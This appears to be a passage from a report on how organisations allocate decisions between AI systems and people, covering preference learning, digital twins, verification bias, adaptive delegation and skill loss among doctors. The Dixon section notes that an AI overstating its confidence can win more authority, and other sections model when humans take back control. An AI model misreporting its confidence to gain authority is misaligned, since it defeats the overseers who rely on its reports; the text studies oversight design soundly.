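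The bank therefore has two reasons to buy predictions. At first, they help it learn the payoffs. Later, it uses them to identify which case it faces, but it needs them only when the two explanations call for different actions, which in this example happens half the time. Agrawal and colleagues find that the need to encourage learning constrains the AI's provider. For instance, charging too much at the start could discourage the tests that create later demand.

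The person does the learning in this model, but the same records could train a machine, because each one contains the explanation, the action and the result. Some consequences never appear in the records, such as the annoyance of a customer whose card fails in a restaurant. An AI can still infer how much the bank cares about them from what its analysts choose. An analyst who approves a payment with a 30% probability of fraud must consider a missed fraud less than 2.3 times as bad as a needless block. If the same analyst blocks a payment at 50%, they must also consider a missed fraud worse than a needless block, which puts the ratio between 1 and 2.3.

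Economists call this method revealed preference. It assumes that the analyst believed the probabilities and chose consistently. It reveals the analyst's preferences, which may differ from the bank's.

### Past choices compared with written instructions

An organisation could instead ask people to state what they want, but people leave things out. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) give the example of a traveller who asks an AI for the cheapest flight and gets one with a very long layover, which the traveller never thought to rule out.

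The researchers compared the two methods in an experiment with 267 adults in the United States. Participants first made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, such as a certain sum and a chance of a larger one. They then wrote a prompt telling an AI how to make similar choices for them, and could look back at their earlier choices as they wrote. After that, they made 13 new choices themselves. The researchers gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 the earlier choices and another the prompt, and measured how often each correctly predicted the new choices. Some of the participants' bonuses depended on what the AI chose, so they had a reason to write useful prompts.

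| What the AI knew about the person | New choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

An AI that knew nothing about the person was right 65% of the time, because many people make the same choices. The 13 choices added nine percentage points to accuracy, and the prompt added six.

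Two choices were enough to match the prompt if they came from the harder questions or from questions designed to reveal departures from standard economic theory. Easy questions were less useful because one lottery in each pair was clearly better or had a much higher average payment, so the answers revealed little about individual tastes.

Prompts did worse mainly because people found their preferences hard to put into words. People wrote an average of 239 characters, while Claude, given the same information, wrote 1,546. Claude's prompts worked about as well as the choices themselves. Prompts written by GPT-5.4 were no better than people's own, so having an AI write the prompt does not always help.

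The advantage of choices over prompts was largest for people who depart from expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk. For example, someone might prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The theory rules this out because the second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four. Among participants who showed no such pattern, prompts and choices worked about equally well. Each additional pattern, up to four, was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 points for the AI given the prompt and 2.6 points for the AI given the choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people's preferences have more parts to describe.

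The AI based on participants' choices did better for 46% of them, the AI based on their prompts did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Participants also had to pick one of the two to act for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the better one, which is not significantly different from chance. Most picked the AI they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the problem was that their expectations were wrong. An organisation should therefore test both methods on choices withheld from the AIs, and not rely on users to know which one represents them better.

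It could also give the AI both kinds of information, but then the AI's training affects which kind it follows. When the prompt and the choices pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 followed it 49% of the time.

### What a 74% match means

In decades of experiments, people have often chosen differently when they faced the same decision again, and no predictor can anticipate a random change of mind. Some of the mismatches behind a 74% match rate may therefore reflect this inconsistency rather than the AI misunderstanding people.

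Suppose a person choosing between two options picks their usual one with probability s, independently each time. They make the same choice on two occasions with probability s² + (1 − s)². A predictor that knows their usual option and always predicts it will be correct with probability s.

| Person picks their usual option | Person makes the same choice twice | Best possible prediction |
|---|---|---|
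| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% |
| 70% | 58% | 70% |

An AI can therefore predict a person's choice more often than the person would repeat it. When given all 13 earlier choices, Ellis and Huang's AI correctly predicted 99% of the easy choices and about 70% of the others. If participants picked their usual option 70% of the time on those other questions, the AI had learned everything about them that could improve its predictions, but if they were perfectly consistent, it was wrong about their preferences on about 30% of those questions. The main results do not measure how consistent participants were, so they fit both explanations.

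A standard economic model of risk attitudes, fitted to the same 13 choices, predicted 75% of the new ones. The AI was therefore using the choices about as well as an established method, and the small number of choices or their randomness probably limited its accuracy.

The match rate also counts all mistakes equally. Someone who barely prefers one lottery loses almost nothing if the AI picks the other. An AI that buys the wrong nonrefundable ticket once in a hundred trips may do more harm than one that orders the wrong lunch every fourth day. Before giving an AI authority, an organisation needs to know how much harm the AI's mismatches cause.

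Peng, Gui and colleagues had a measure of people's consistency in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (2025). They gave an AI each person's answers to 500 questions to create a "digital twin", then compared people with their twins on 164 outcomes across 19 studies. Accuracy here is 100% minus the average gap between the person's answer and the twin's, measured as a percentage of the scale.

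| Source of the answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random answers | 62.9% |
| Digital twins | 74.8% |
| The same people answering again | 81.7% |

Two earlier studies divided accuracy by people's own consistency and reported scores of 85% and 88%. By that method, these twins would score 92%, but random answers would score 77%. A fairer method uses random answers as the baseline, and the twins then close 63% of the gap between random answers and people's own consistency. That figure is approximate because consistency was measured on different questions.

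Twins given only 14 demographic facts, such as age and income, were about as accurate as those given all 500 answers. The extra detail improved the correlation between people's answers and their twins', but only to about 0.2 on average. It helped predict which people would give higher answers than others, but not the exact answer a person would give. A bank might use such twins to rank customers roughly by risk tolerance, but would have little reason to let a twin choose a particular customer's investments.

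### Where to put the preferences

Once an organisation has learned a preference, it can build it into the AI's training or apply it to the AI's predictions afterwards. For a yes-or-no decision, the judgment can fit into one number. If a false positive (acting when there was no need) costs c_FP and a false negative (failing to act when there was a need) costs c_FN, Gans gives the rule as: act when the probability is at least

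c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

With the bank's costs of 40 and 60, this gives the 40% threshold used earlier. Gans's separation result supports estimating calibrated probabilities first and applying the threshold afterwards.

The proof first shows that spread-out probabilities are worth at least as much, on average, as probabilities bunched around the same mean. Each action's expected payoff is a straight line when plotted against the probability. Someone who always takes the best action follows whichever line is highest, so the value of the decision is convex in the probability. The proof then shows that weighted training can cause bunching, because it reduces the reward for learning distinctions that take effort.

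Suppose a calibrated AI gives half of the flagged payments a 10% probability of fraud and the other half 50%. The bank approves the first half and blocks the second, and its errors cost an average of 13 per payment. If, after weighted training, the AI can only separate a 25% group from a 35% group, both fall below the threshold for blocking. The bank then approves every payment, and its errors cost an average of 18. Lowering the threshold would not recover the loss, because blocking the 35% group would cost more than approving it.

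The theorem also assumes that one of the two trained AIs is more informative than the other overall. In practice, each might be better than the other at distinguishing some cases, and then the theorem would not rank them.

Separation does not require a person to supply the costs of errors, because another AI could estimate them from past choices.

The advice can reverse when people find probabilities hard to use. Gans assumes that an AI's output takes more effort to use when it contains more information. Suppose calibrated probabilities contain three units of information and would improve each decision by 5, while the output of an AI with built-in preferences contains one unit and would improve each decision by 4. The table shows the net benefit to an analyst who can also ignore the AI.

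| Cost of taking in one unit | Calibrated probabilities | Built-in preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 (ignored) | 2 |

If the analyst would use either AI, building in preferences is better when the cost per unit of information exceeds the value lost divided by the information saved, a ratio of 1/2 in this example. Busy or poorly trained staff are therefore more likely to benefit from built-in preferences.

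The reversal depends on people having to use the AI's raw output. Gans points out that a designer can often keep the calibrated training and convert its probabilities into risk bands or recommendations. If the bank's software applied the 40% threshold itself and showed only "approve" or "block", the analyst would benefit from the better predictions with little effort.

Gans extends the argument to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to produce answers that people rate highly. If r is an answer's rating, this training multiplies the probability of the answer by a factor proportional to

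exp(r/λ),

where a smaller λ lets the model move further from its original behaviour. Suppose a model writes a gentle reply and a blunt one equally often, and raters score them 0.9 and 0.5. With a λ of 0.1, the trained model writes the gentle reply 98% of the time. Users who agree with the raters now get an average value of 0.89 instead of 0.70. A user with the opposite tastes gets 0.51, but could have had 0.9 by choosing between the original model's two drafts. Training in one set of preferences thus saves users the work of choosing and makes the model less useful to people who want something else. If the ratings reward the wrong thing, stronger training also magnifies the mistake.

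### More data and better models

An AI could learn far more about someone than 13 choices reveal, for example from years of messages and purchases. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) used ten years of personal messages to build an AI imitation of one of the paper's authors. The author's friends and colleagues then chatted with two hidden participants and guessed which was the author. The AI won 7 of 10 rounds against a friend who was also imitating the author, but the real author beat it in 13 of 20.

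Neither result differs significantly from chance, though the game had too few rounds to detect anything but a large difference. The game also tests whether an AI can write like a person, which is easier to learn from messages than how that person would make decisions. Wellyanto and colleagues cite related research in which models trained on someone's messages were better at capturing their everyday style, while systems that looked up relevant messages were better at capturing their opinions and preferences.

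The evidence on whether better models would help is mixed. Peng and colleagues used GPT-4.1, a model from early 2025, and a newer one might make better use of 500 answers. But Ellis and Huang got similar results from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the economic model did as well as either. A stronger AI cannot extract information that isn't in a handful of choices. More choices raised the match rate, although each one added less than the last.

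Learning preferences from past decisions may work well enough for frequent decisions with small stakes. A bank can collect thousands of its analysts' decisions about similar payments, and random variation in those decisions tends to average out. It is much harder to learn one person's preferences about something they decide once or twice in a lifetime.

### Many traits, new cases and unsettled preferences

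Some decisions depend on many features. *Artificial Intelligence Clones* (Liang, 2025) models a choice between meeting a few people in person and letting AI clones search a large pool. In a hiring example, an AI clone of the manager interviews AI clones of the applicants.

Each person is a point with one coordinate for each of k traits, and the manager wants the applicant closest to an ideal point. When the manager meets an applicant in person, the manager sees exactly how close the applicant is to that ideal. A clone's position is the person's true position plus a random error in each trait.

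With a single trait that ranges from −1 to 1, the best of m applicants met in person is on average 1/(m + 1) from the ideal. Searching a larger pool of AI clones cannot reduce that distance to zero, because two clones may match perfectly when the people they represent do not. If each clone's error has a standard deviation of 0.05, meeting 17 people is better than searching any number of clones.

As the number of traits grows, the required number of meetings falls to two. In a simulation with larger errors (a variance of 0.05) and 10,000 clones, meeting two people became the better option once there were about 150 traits.

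At 150 traits, meeting two applicants in person is barely better than choosing one at random. The better of the two is on average 0.990 from the ideal, compared with 0.993 for a random applicant. Two meetings beat the clones because the clones have become almost useless. The model also assumes that managers judge applicants perfectly in person, which the study of hiring tests gives reason to doubt. And clones remain useful if a few traits determine most of what matters or predict the others.

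Liang's limit applies to searching more clones, but more accurate clones can still improve the match. For any fixed number of traits, the distance approaches zero as the clones' errors disappear. While errors remain, clones could treat people unequally. Liang shows that if the AI has better data on one of two otherwise identical groups, then in a large pool it will match the manager with someone from that group more than half the time. An applicant could miss out on a job just because they have shared little online.

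New kinds of decision pose a different difficulty because there may be no past choices that show what people want. Ellis and Huang designed their second set of lotteries to resemble the first, so their match rates do not show how an AI would handle an unfamiliar choice. Suppose a bank sees its first dispute over a purchase that a customer's AI agent made without asking. The bank has no past decision on who should bear the loss. An AI or a person could reason from similar disputes, but a person could also ask the bank's managers what they now want.

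Sometimes a person has not yet formed a preference. Bundorf and Polyakova's patients, for example, often form theirs with a doctor's help. An AI might still predict which preference they will form. If 80 of 100 similar patients would choose surgery after a discussion, predicting surgery for everyone would be right 80% of the time. But operating on all 100 without the discussion would impose surgery on 20 people who would have refused it, and the other 80 would never have weighed the choice for themselves.

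Even plentiful data can leave a person's preferences in doubt. Someone may tell an AI to help them save money and then keep choosing to spend it. Ellis and Huang note that temptation, or a wish to look good, can make what people say differ from what they do. To act for this person, the AI must give priority to either their words or their choices, and more examples of both will not settle which.

### Decisions that belong to a person by right

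An AI that could predict someone's vote with 99% accuracy would still have no authority to cast it. On one view, the same is true of decisions about whom to marry or whether to accept medical treatment. These decisions belong to the person because it is their life, not because they are the best predictor of their own preferences.

An economist could try to capture this by giving the act of deciding a value of its own. Suppose an AI matches a person's choice with probability m, a mismatch costs the person L, and deciding for themselves is worth d. They should let the AI decide only if the time it saves is worth more than

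(1 − m)L + d.

If m is 74%, L is $10 and d is $1, the time must be worth more than $3.60. If the AI is perfect, the time need only be worth more than $1. The laboratory participants who kept authority at a cost to themselves may have valued deciding in this way.

A right, by contrast, transfers only with its holder's consent, however well an AI predicts their preferences and however large the saving. Someone who lets an AI order their groceries has used their authority and can take the task back. But consent may be poorly informed. Ellis and Huang's participants could not reliably tell which AI represented them better, so a person's agreement is weak evidence that an AI knows what they want.

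The argument also covers fewer human decisions than it first seems to. A patient may have a right to decide about their own treatment, but a hiring manager has no similar right to choose the company's staff. The manager decides on the company's behalf, so the company can give that authority to an AI if that serves it better. Applicants may have a claim to a fair hearing from the company, but that claim does not guarantee the manager's role.

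Predicting a person's preferences can still be useful when that person has the right to decide. A doctor should ask a conscious patient about an operation even if an AI is almost certain of the answer. But if the patient is unconscious and left no instructions, an AI that has learned from their past choices might predict their wishes better than a relative could.

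## Revising who decides as the AI and human skills change

Even a good allocation of decisions may have to change as vendors update their models, the mix of cases shifts, and staff gain or lose skill. In the fact-checking calculations, for example, switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol left far fewer cases for people to decide.

It can be hard for an organisation to tell whether it should change who decides, because the current arrangement determines what evidence it collects. If the AI decides every case, nobody learns how well the staff would have done alone. If staff can overrule the AI, the organisation may never learn whether the AI was right in the cases they overruled.

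### How a wrong belief about the machine can last

*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models a decision-maker who supervises a machine without knowing whether it is better than they are. Suppose a doctor and an AI each assess whether a patient has a disease. The doctor weighs the two assessments and orders a biopsy if the disease seems likely enough. A biopsy reveals the truth, and the doctor then updates their belief about the AI. Without a biopsy, the doctor's belief stays the same. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this verification bias.

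Let b be the probability the doctor assigns to the AI being the better kind. A better AI flags a share h_B of sick patients and f_B of healthy ones, and a worse AI flags h_W and f_W. After a flagged patient has a biopsy, the doctor multiplies the odds b/(1 − b) by h_B/h_W if it shows that the patient is sick and by f_B/f_W if it shows that the patient is healthy.

Suppose an AI could be one of two types. The better type flags 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, while the worse type flags 60% and 20%. The doctor flags 75% and 15%. Each flag that proves correct multiplies the odds that the AI is the better type by 1.5, and each false alarm halves them.

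If 100 of 1,000 patients are sick and the AI is the better kind, it flags 90 sick patients and 90 healthy ones. A doctor who follows it sees one false alarm for every confirmed flag, and each such pair multiplies the odds that the AI is the better kind by 0.75. The doctor's trust falls even though the AI is performing as a better AI should, because the doctor has overlooked the 820 patients it did not flag. A worse AI would have flagged 240 patients instead of 180, so the lower number of flags was evidence in the AI's favour.

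As the doctor's trust in the AI falls, they go back to their own judgment and order biopsies for some patients the AI had cleared. Most of these patients are healthy, so the doctor's trust recovers, restarting a cycle that De Véricourt and Gurkan prove never ends.

The opposite mistake, trusting the worse kind of AI, can be permanent. If half of the 1,000 patients are sick, a doctor who follows this AI sees 300 confirmed flags and 100 false alarms. Every three confirmed flags and one false alarm multiply the doctor's odds that the AI is the better kind by about 1.7. The other 200 sick patients never have a biopsy, so the doctor doesn't learn that the AI missed them. A doctor who started out sceptical would have found some of those misses. Early luck can therefore determine whether the doctor ends up certain that the AI is worse or certain that it is better.

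The result depends on p, the share of patients who are sick. The doctor's trust rises while following the AI only if

p·h·log(h_B/h_W) + (1 − p)·f·log(f_B/f_W) > 0,

where h and f are the AI's true rates. In this example, the cut-off is 16% for a better AI and 36% for a worse one.

| Share of patients who are sick | If the AI is better | If the AI is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Below 16% | The doctor wavers forever | The doctor learns the truth |
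| 16% to 36% | The doctor learns the truth | The doctor learns the truth |
| Above 36% | The doctor learns the truth | The doctor may come to trust it for good |

These results assume that a better AI is good enough to follow whenever it disagrees with the doctor, and that a worse one is bad enough to ignore. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that the doctor would always learn whether the AI is better if they saw the outcome for every patient, or if they drew the right conclusions from the AI's advice on patients who had no biopsy.

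Mild mistrust can also help a doctor judge an AI correctly. When half the patients are sick, a doctor who gives the AI's errors twice their proper weight will learn whether the AI is better or worse than the doctor, but one who gives them more than about 2.5 times their proper weight may permanently reject a better AI.

### Adjusting authority as evidence arrives

An organisation can also give the AI partial authority and adjust the amount over time. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, models an organisation that receives one recommendation from an AI, u_AI, and another from a process it has already validated, u_Ref. It carries out

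a·u_AI + (1 − a)·u_Ref,

where a is the AI's authority, between 0 and 1. Before setting a, the organisation considers seven state variables:

- its belief about hidden conditions, such as the probability of a market crisis
- the AI's recommendation
- the validated process's recommendation
- Belief-at-Risk, a measure of the danger of acting on the current belief
- the AI's stated confidence
- the AI's record of reliability
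- any other validation checks.

It then chooses the a that maximises its payoff in this period plus the discounted value it expects from later ones. The payoff in each period is

expected return − λ₁·risk − λ₂·a·(Belief-at-Risk) − λ₃·(distance from u_Ref)² − λ₄·cost of intervening,

where the λs express how cautious the organisation is. Belief-at-Risk is H(1 + D)C. H is the uncertainty of the belief on a scale from 0 to 1, D measures how far the belief has just moved, and C is the expected loss.

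Suppose the validated process recommends holding 40% of a fund in shares and the AI recommends 60%. Following the AI fully would add 4 to the expected return, λ₂ is 1, and departing from the validated process carries a penalty of 2.5a², where a is the AI's authority. Ignoring the other terms and the future, the best a is (4 − Belief-at-Risk)/5. A crisis would cost the fund 10. When the probability of a crisis is 10%, Belief-at-Risk is 0.47 and the AI's authority is 71%. If the probability rises to 30%, Belief-at-Risk rises to 3.05 and the AI's authority falls to 19%, which reduces the fund's holding of shares from 54% to 44%.

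Dixon proves that a rise in Belief-at-Risk never increases the AI's authority, that a change in the AI's stated confidence alone has no effect on that authority, and that better evidence never reduces it. These results follow almost directly from the model's objective and assumptions.

In simulations, the adaptive policy scored higher than five simpler rules when the AI was fragile, improving or good. When the AI was persistently poor, a rule that pulled decisions back towards the validated process did better. Dixon scored every rule on an objective close to the one the adaptive policy maximises, which gives that policy an advantage. In a replay of historical market data, its investment performance was competitive. Neither the simulations nor the replay tested the policy in a working organisation.

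The policy has a weakness for oversight because the organisation updates its belief using the AI's own probabilities. An AI that wrongly reports calm conditions with great certainty therefore lowers Belief-at-Risk and receives more authority. Blending also suits quantities such as shareholdings better than yes-or-no decisions such as hiring, which have no intermediate option.

### Taking control back when failures cluster

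When an AI agent works on one task for hours, one mistake can lead to another. For example, a coding agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file, and the result of that edit may then mislead it again. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) studies when a person should take over from such an agent and when they should hand the work back.

They distinguish false beliefs about the project from invalid actions. The expected rate of failures of type i at time t is

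λᵢ(t) = μᵢ + the sum of φᵢⱼ(t − s) over all past failures,

where s is the time of a past failure and j is its type. The base rate is μᵢ, and φᵢⱼ is the extra risk that a past failure leaves behind. That extra risk fades with time, and human checking reduces it.

Suppose an agent has a base rate of 0.1 failures an hour, and each failure raises the rate by 0.5, an increase that halves every hour. If the agent failed an hour ago and again just now, its rate is 0.85. If a failure costs 50, and human control prevents failures but costs an extra 20 an hour, a person should take over whenever the rate exceeds 0.4. Here, they should hand the work back after about 80 minutes, when the rate has fallen to 0.4.

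In the full model, the supervisor observes the time, the quality of the project, who is in control and the record of past failures. The supervisor chooses how to do the work and how carefully to check it while a person is in control. The supervisor also chooses the rate of switching at all times, where a rate of two an hour means an average wait of 30 minutes. These choices aim to maximise the value of the project minus the costs of work, checking, handovers and instability. Yan and colleagues note that critical failures may need an immediate override, which the model leaves out.

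Their evidence that failures cluster comes from real logs. A model that used the history of failures predicted new ones better than a model that did not, both in 78 coding sessions with 52 failures and in a benchmark with 270 failures among 9,017 decisions. The analysis was exploratory, and the labels for the coding failures were provisional.

The results about switching all come from simulations. A reinforcement-learning program found the policies by trial and error. Higher scores (closer to zero) are better.

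| Policy | Score, AI in control at the start | Score, human in control at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Switch, using the timing of past failures | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Switch, knowing only the number of past failures | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| AI in control throughout | −98.1 | – |
| Human in control throughout | – | −96.0 |

When the human started in control, switching without information about timing was worse than never switching. The best policy also varied greatly with the assumptions. When the AI started in control, people took over for 0.9% of the time if past failures had half the baseline effect on new ones, 46.4% at the baseline and 73.6% at one and a half times the baseline. An organisation would therefore need a good estimate of how strongly its agent's failures cluster. It would also need to test the simulation's assumptions that checking stops failures from spreading and that the supervisor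 notices each failure at once.

### Evidence that people lose skill

Neither model allows for people getting worse at a task while the AI does it. The most direct evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews Budzyń and colleagues' study of four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection tool in late 2021, then carried out some colonoscopies with it and others without.

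The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those performed without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The number of advanced adenomas per patient did not change.

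The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. Zhou notes that it is unclear whether the later patients who went without AI were chosen at random, and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, but adenomas are more common in men, so this should have raised the detection rate.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI tool, in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

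| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. But for the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is consistent with a fall to about 23%. The less experienced doctors had been practising for longer by the final phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

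The two studies may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls reassuring. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, classes the Polish result as a "signal", meaning it rests on one study or on a design open to other explanations. Organisations therefore have reason to measure their staff's unaided skill rather than assume it will fall.

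### What skill loss does to a human reserve

If skill does fall, people become less useful as a reserve for the cases where the AI fails. Suppose the hiring AI has a reliability of 0.76, with α at 0.8, β at 0.3 and effort costing e²/2 as before. Let k be the manager's skill, so that effort e succeeds with probability ke. If the AI has authority, the manager chooses an effort of k(1 − E), and the company's payoff is

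E + αk²(1 − E)².

Skill is squared because a less skilled manager gains less from trying and so tries less. The table compares full skill with 80% of full skill, roughly the same proportional fall as in the Polish study.

| Arrangement | Payoff, full skill | Payoff, skill at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| AI has authority | 0.806 | 0.789 |
| Manager has authority, with AI | 0.791 | 0.780 |
| Manager alone, no AI | 0.800 | 0.512 |

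The company is right to adopt the AI, which raises its payoff from 0.800 to 0.806. After the manager's skill falls, the payoff drops to 0.789, lower than before the company had an AI. But if the company reviewed the decision at that point, it would do better to keep the AI, because removing it would cut the payoff to 0.512 until the manager's skill recovered. The payoff would also fall to 0.512 during an AI outage.

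Regular practice could prevent this. Suppose the manager fills a fifth of the vacancies without AI, and that this is enough to preserve full skill. The average payoff is then 0.805, so practice lowers the average payoff by about 0.001 per vacancy but prevents a loss of 0.017. Nobody yet knows how much practice is enough. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to skill loss.

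### A review procedure

An organisation can combine practice with measurement by holding out some cases from its usual arrangement.

1. Choose the held-out cases at random. Staff decide some without seeing the AI's output, and the AI decides others alone. Where that is too risky, the organisation records the AI's answer and lets a person decide.
2. Find out the truth about these cases, including those in which nobody would normally act. A bank can approve a few small payments that it would otherwise block. A hospital cannot order biopsies at random, but it can follow up the patients it sends home.
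3. Repeat the estimates after each model change. The new version can first run on old held-out cases that were not in its training data, which takes no staff time. The organisation then measures how staff respond to its advice.
4. Set in advance which results would move authority in either direction.

If an organisation records the AI's answer before staff see it, it can compare the AI alone with AI-assisted staff on the same cases. Suppose that, out of 1,000 cases, only the AI is right in 90 and only the assisted staff are right in 60. The AI's accuracy is then 3 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 5.4. If some errors are more serious than others, the organisation should compare payoffs instead of accuracy.

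Tracking human skill takes more cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the one in Poland, an organisation would need about 820 unaided cases before the change and another 820 after it. Most organisations would have to pool results across staff to get that many. They could also plant errors in the AI's output to test whether reviewers still notice its mistakes.

The figures in this set of rules are illustrative.

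| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The whole confidence interval favours the AI by at least 1 point in two reviews running | The AI decides this kind of case |
| The whole interval favours assisted staff in two reviews running | Staff decide this kind of case |
| Unaided accuracy is 3 points below its level when the AI arrived | Staff get more practice, and the organisation tests again before giving the AI more authority |
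| The AI makes three serious errors in a day | Staff take over at once |
| The vendor changes the model | Staff check all of its decisions until the new estimates are ready |

Under the rule on unaided accuracy, the organisation cannot use a loss of human skill caused by the AI as a reason to give the AI more authority. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy also addresses skill in its *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, which covers maintaining competence as well as initial training.

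Requiring two favourable reviews in a row before moving authority protects against chance results. Suppose the AI and the staff are equally good, and the organisation reviews them every month using new cases. If it moved authority to the AI as soon as one confidence interval lay wholly in the AI's favour, it would have a 26% chance of doing so within a year. Requiring two such results in a row reduces that chance below 1%, but delays the move by a month when the AI really is better.
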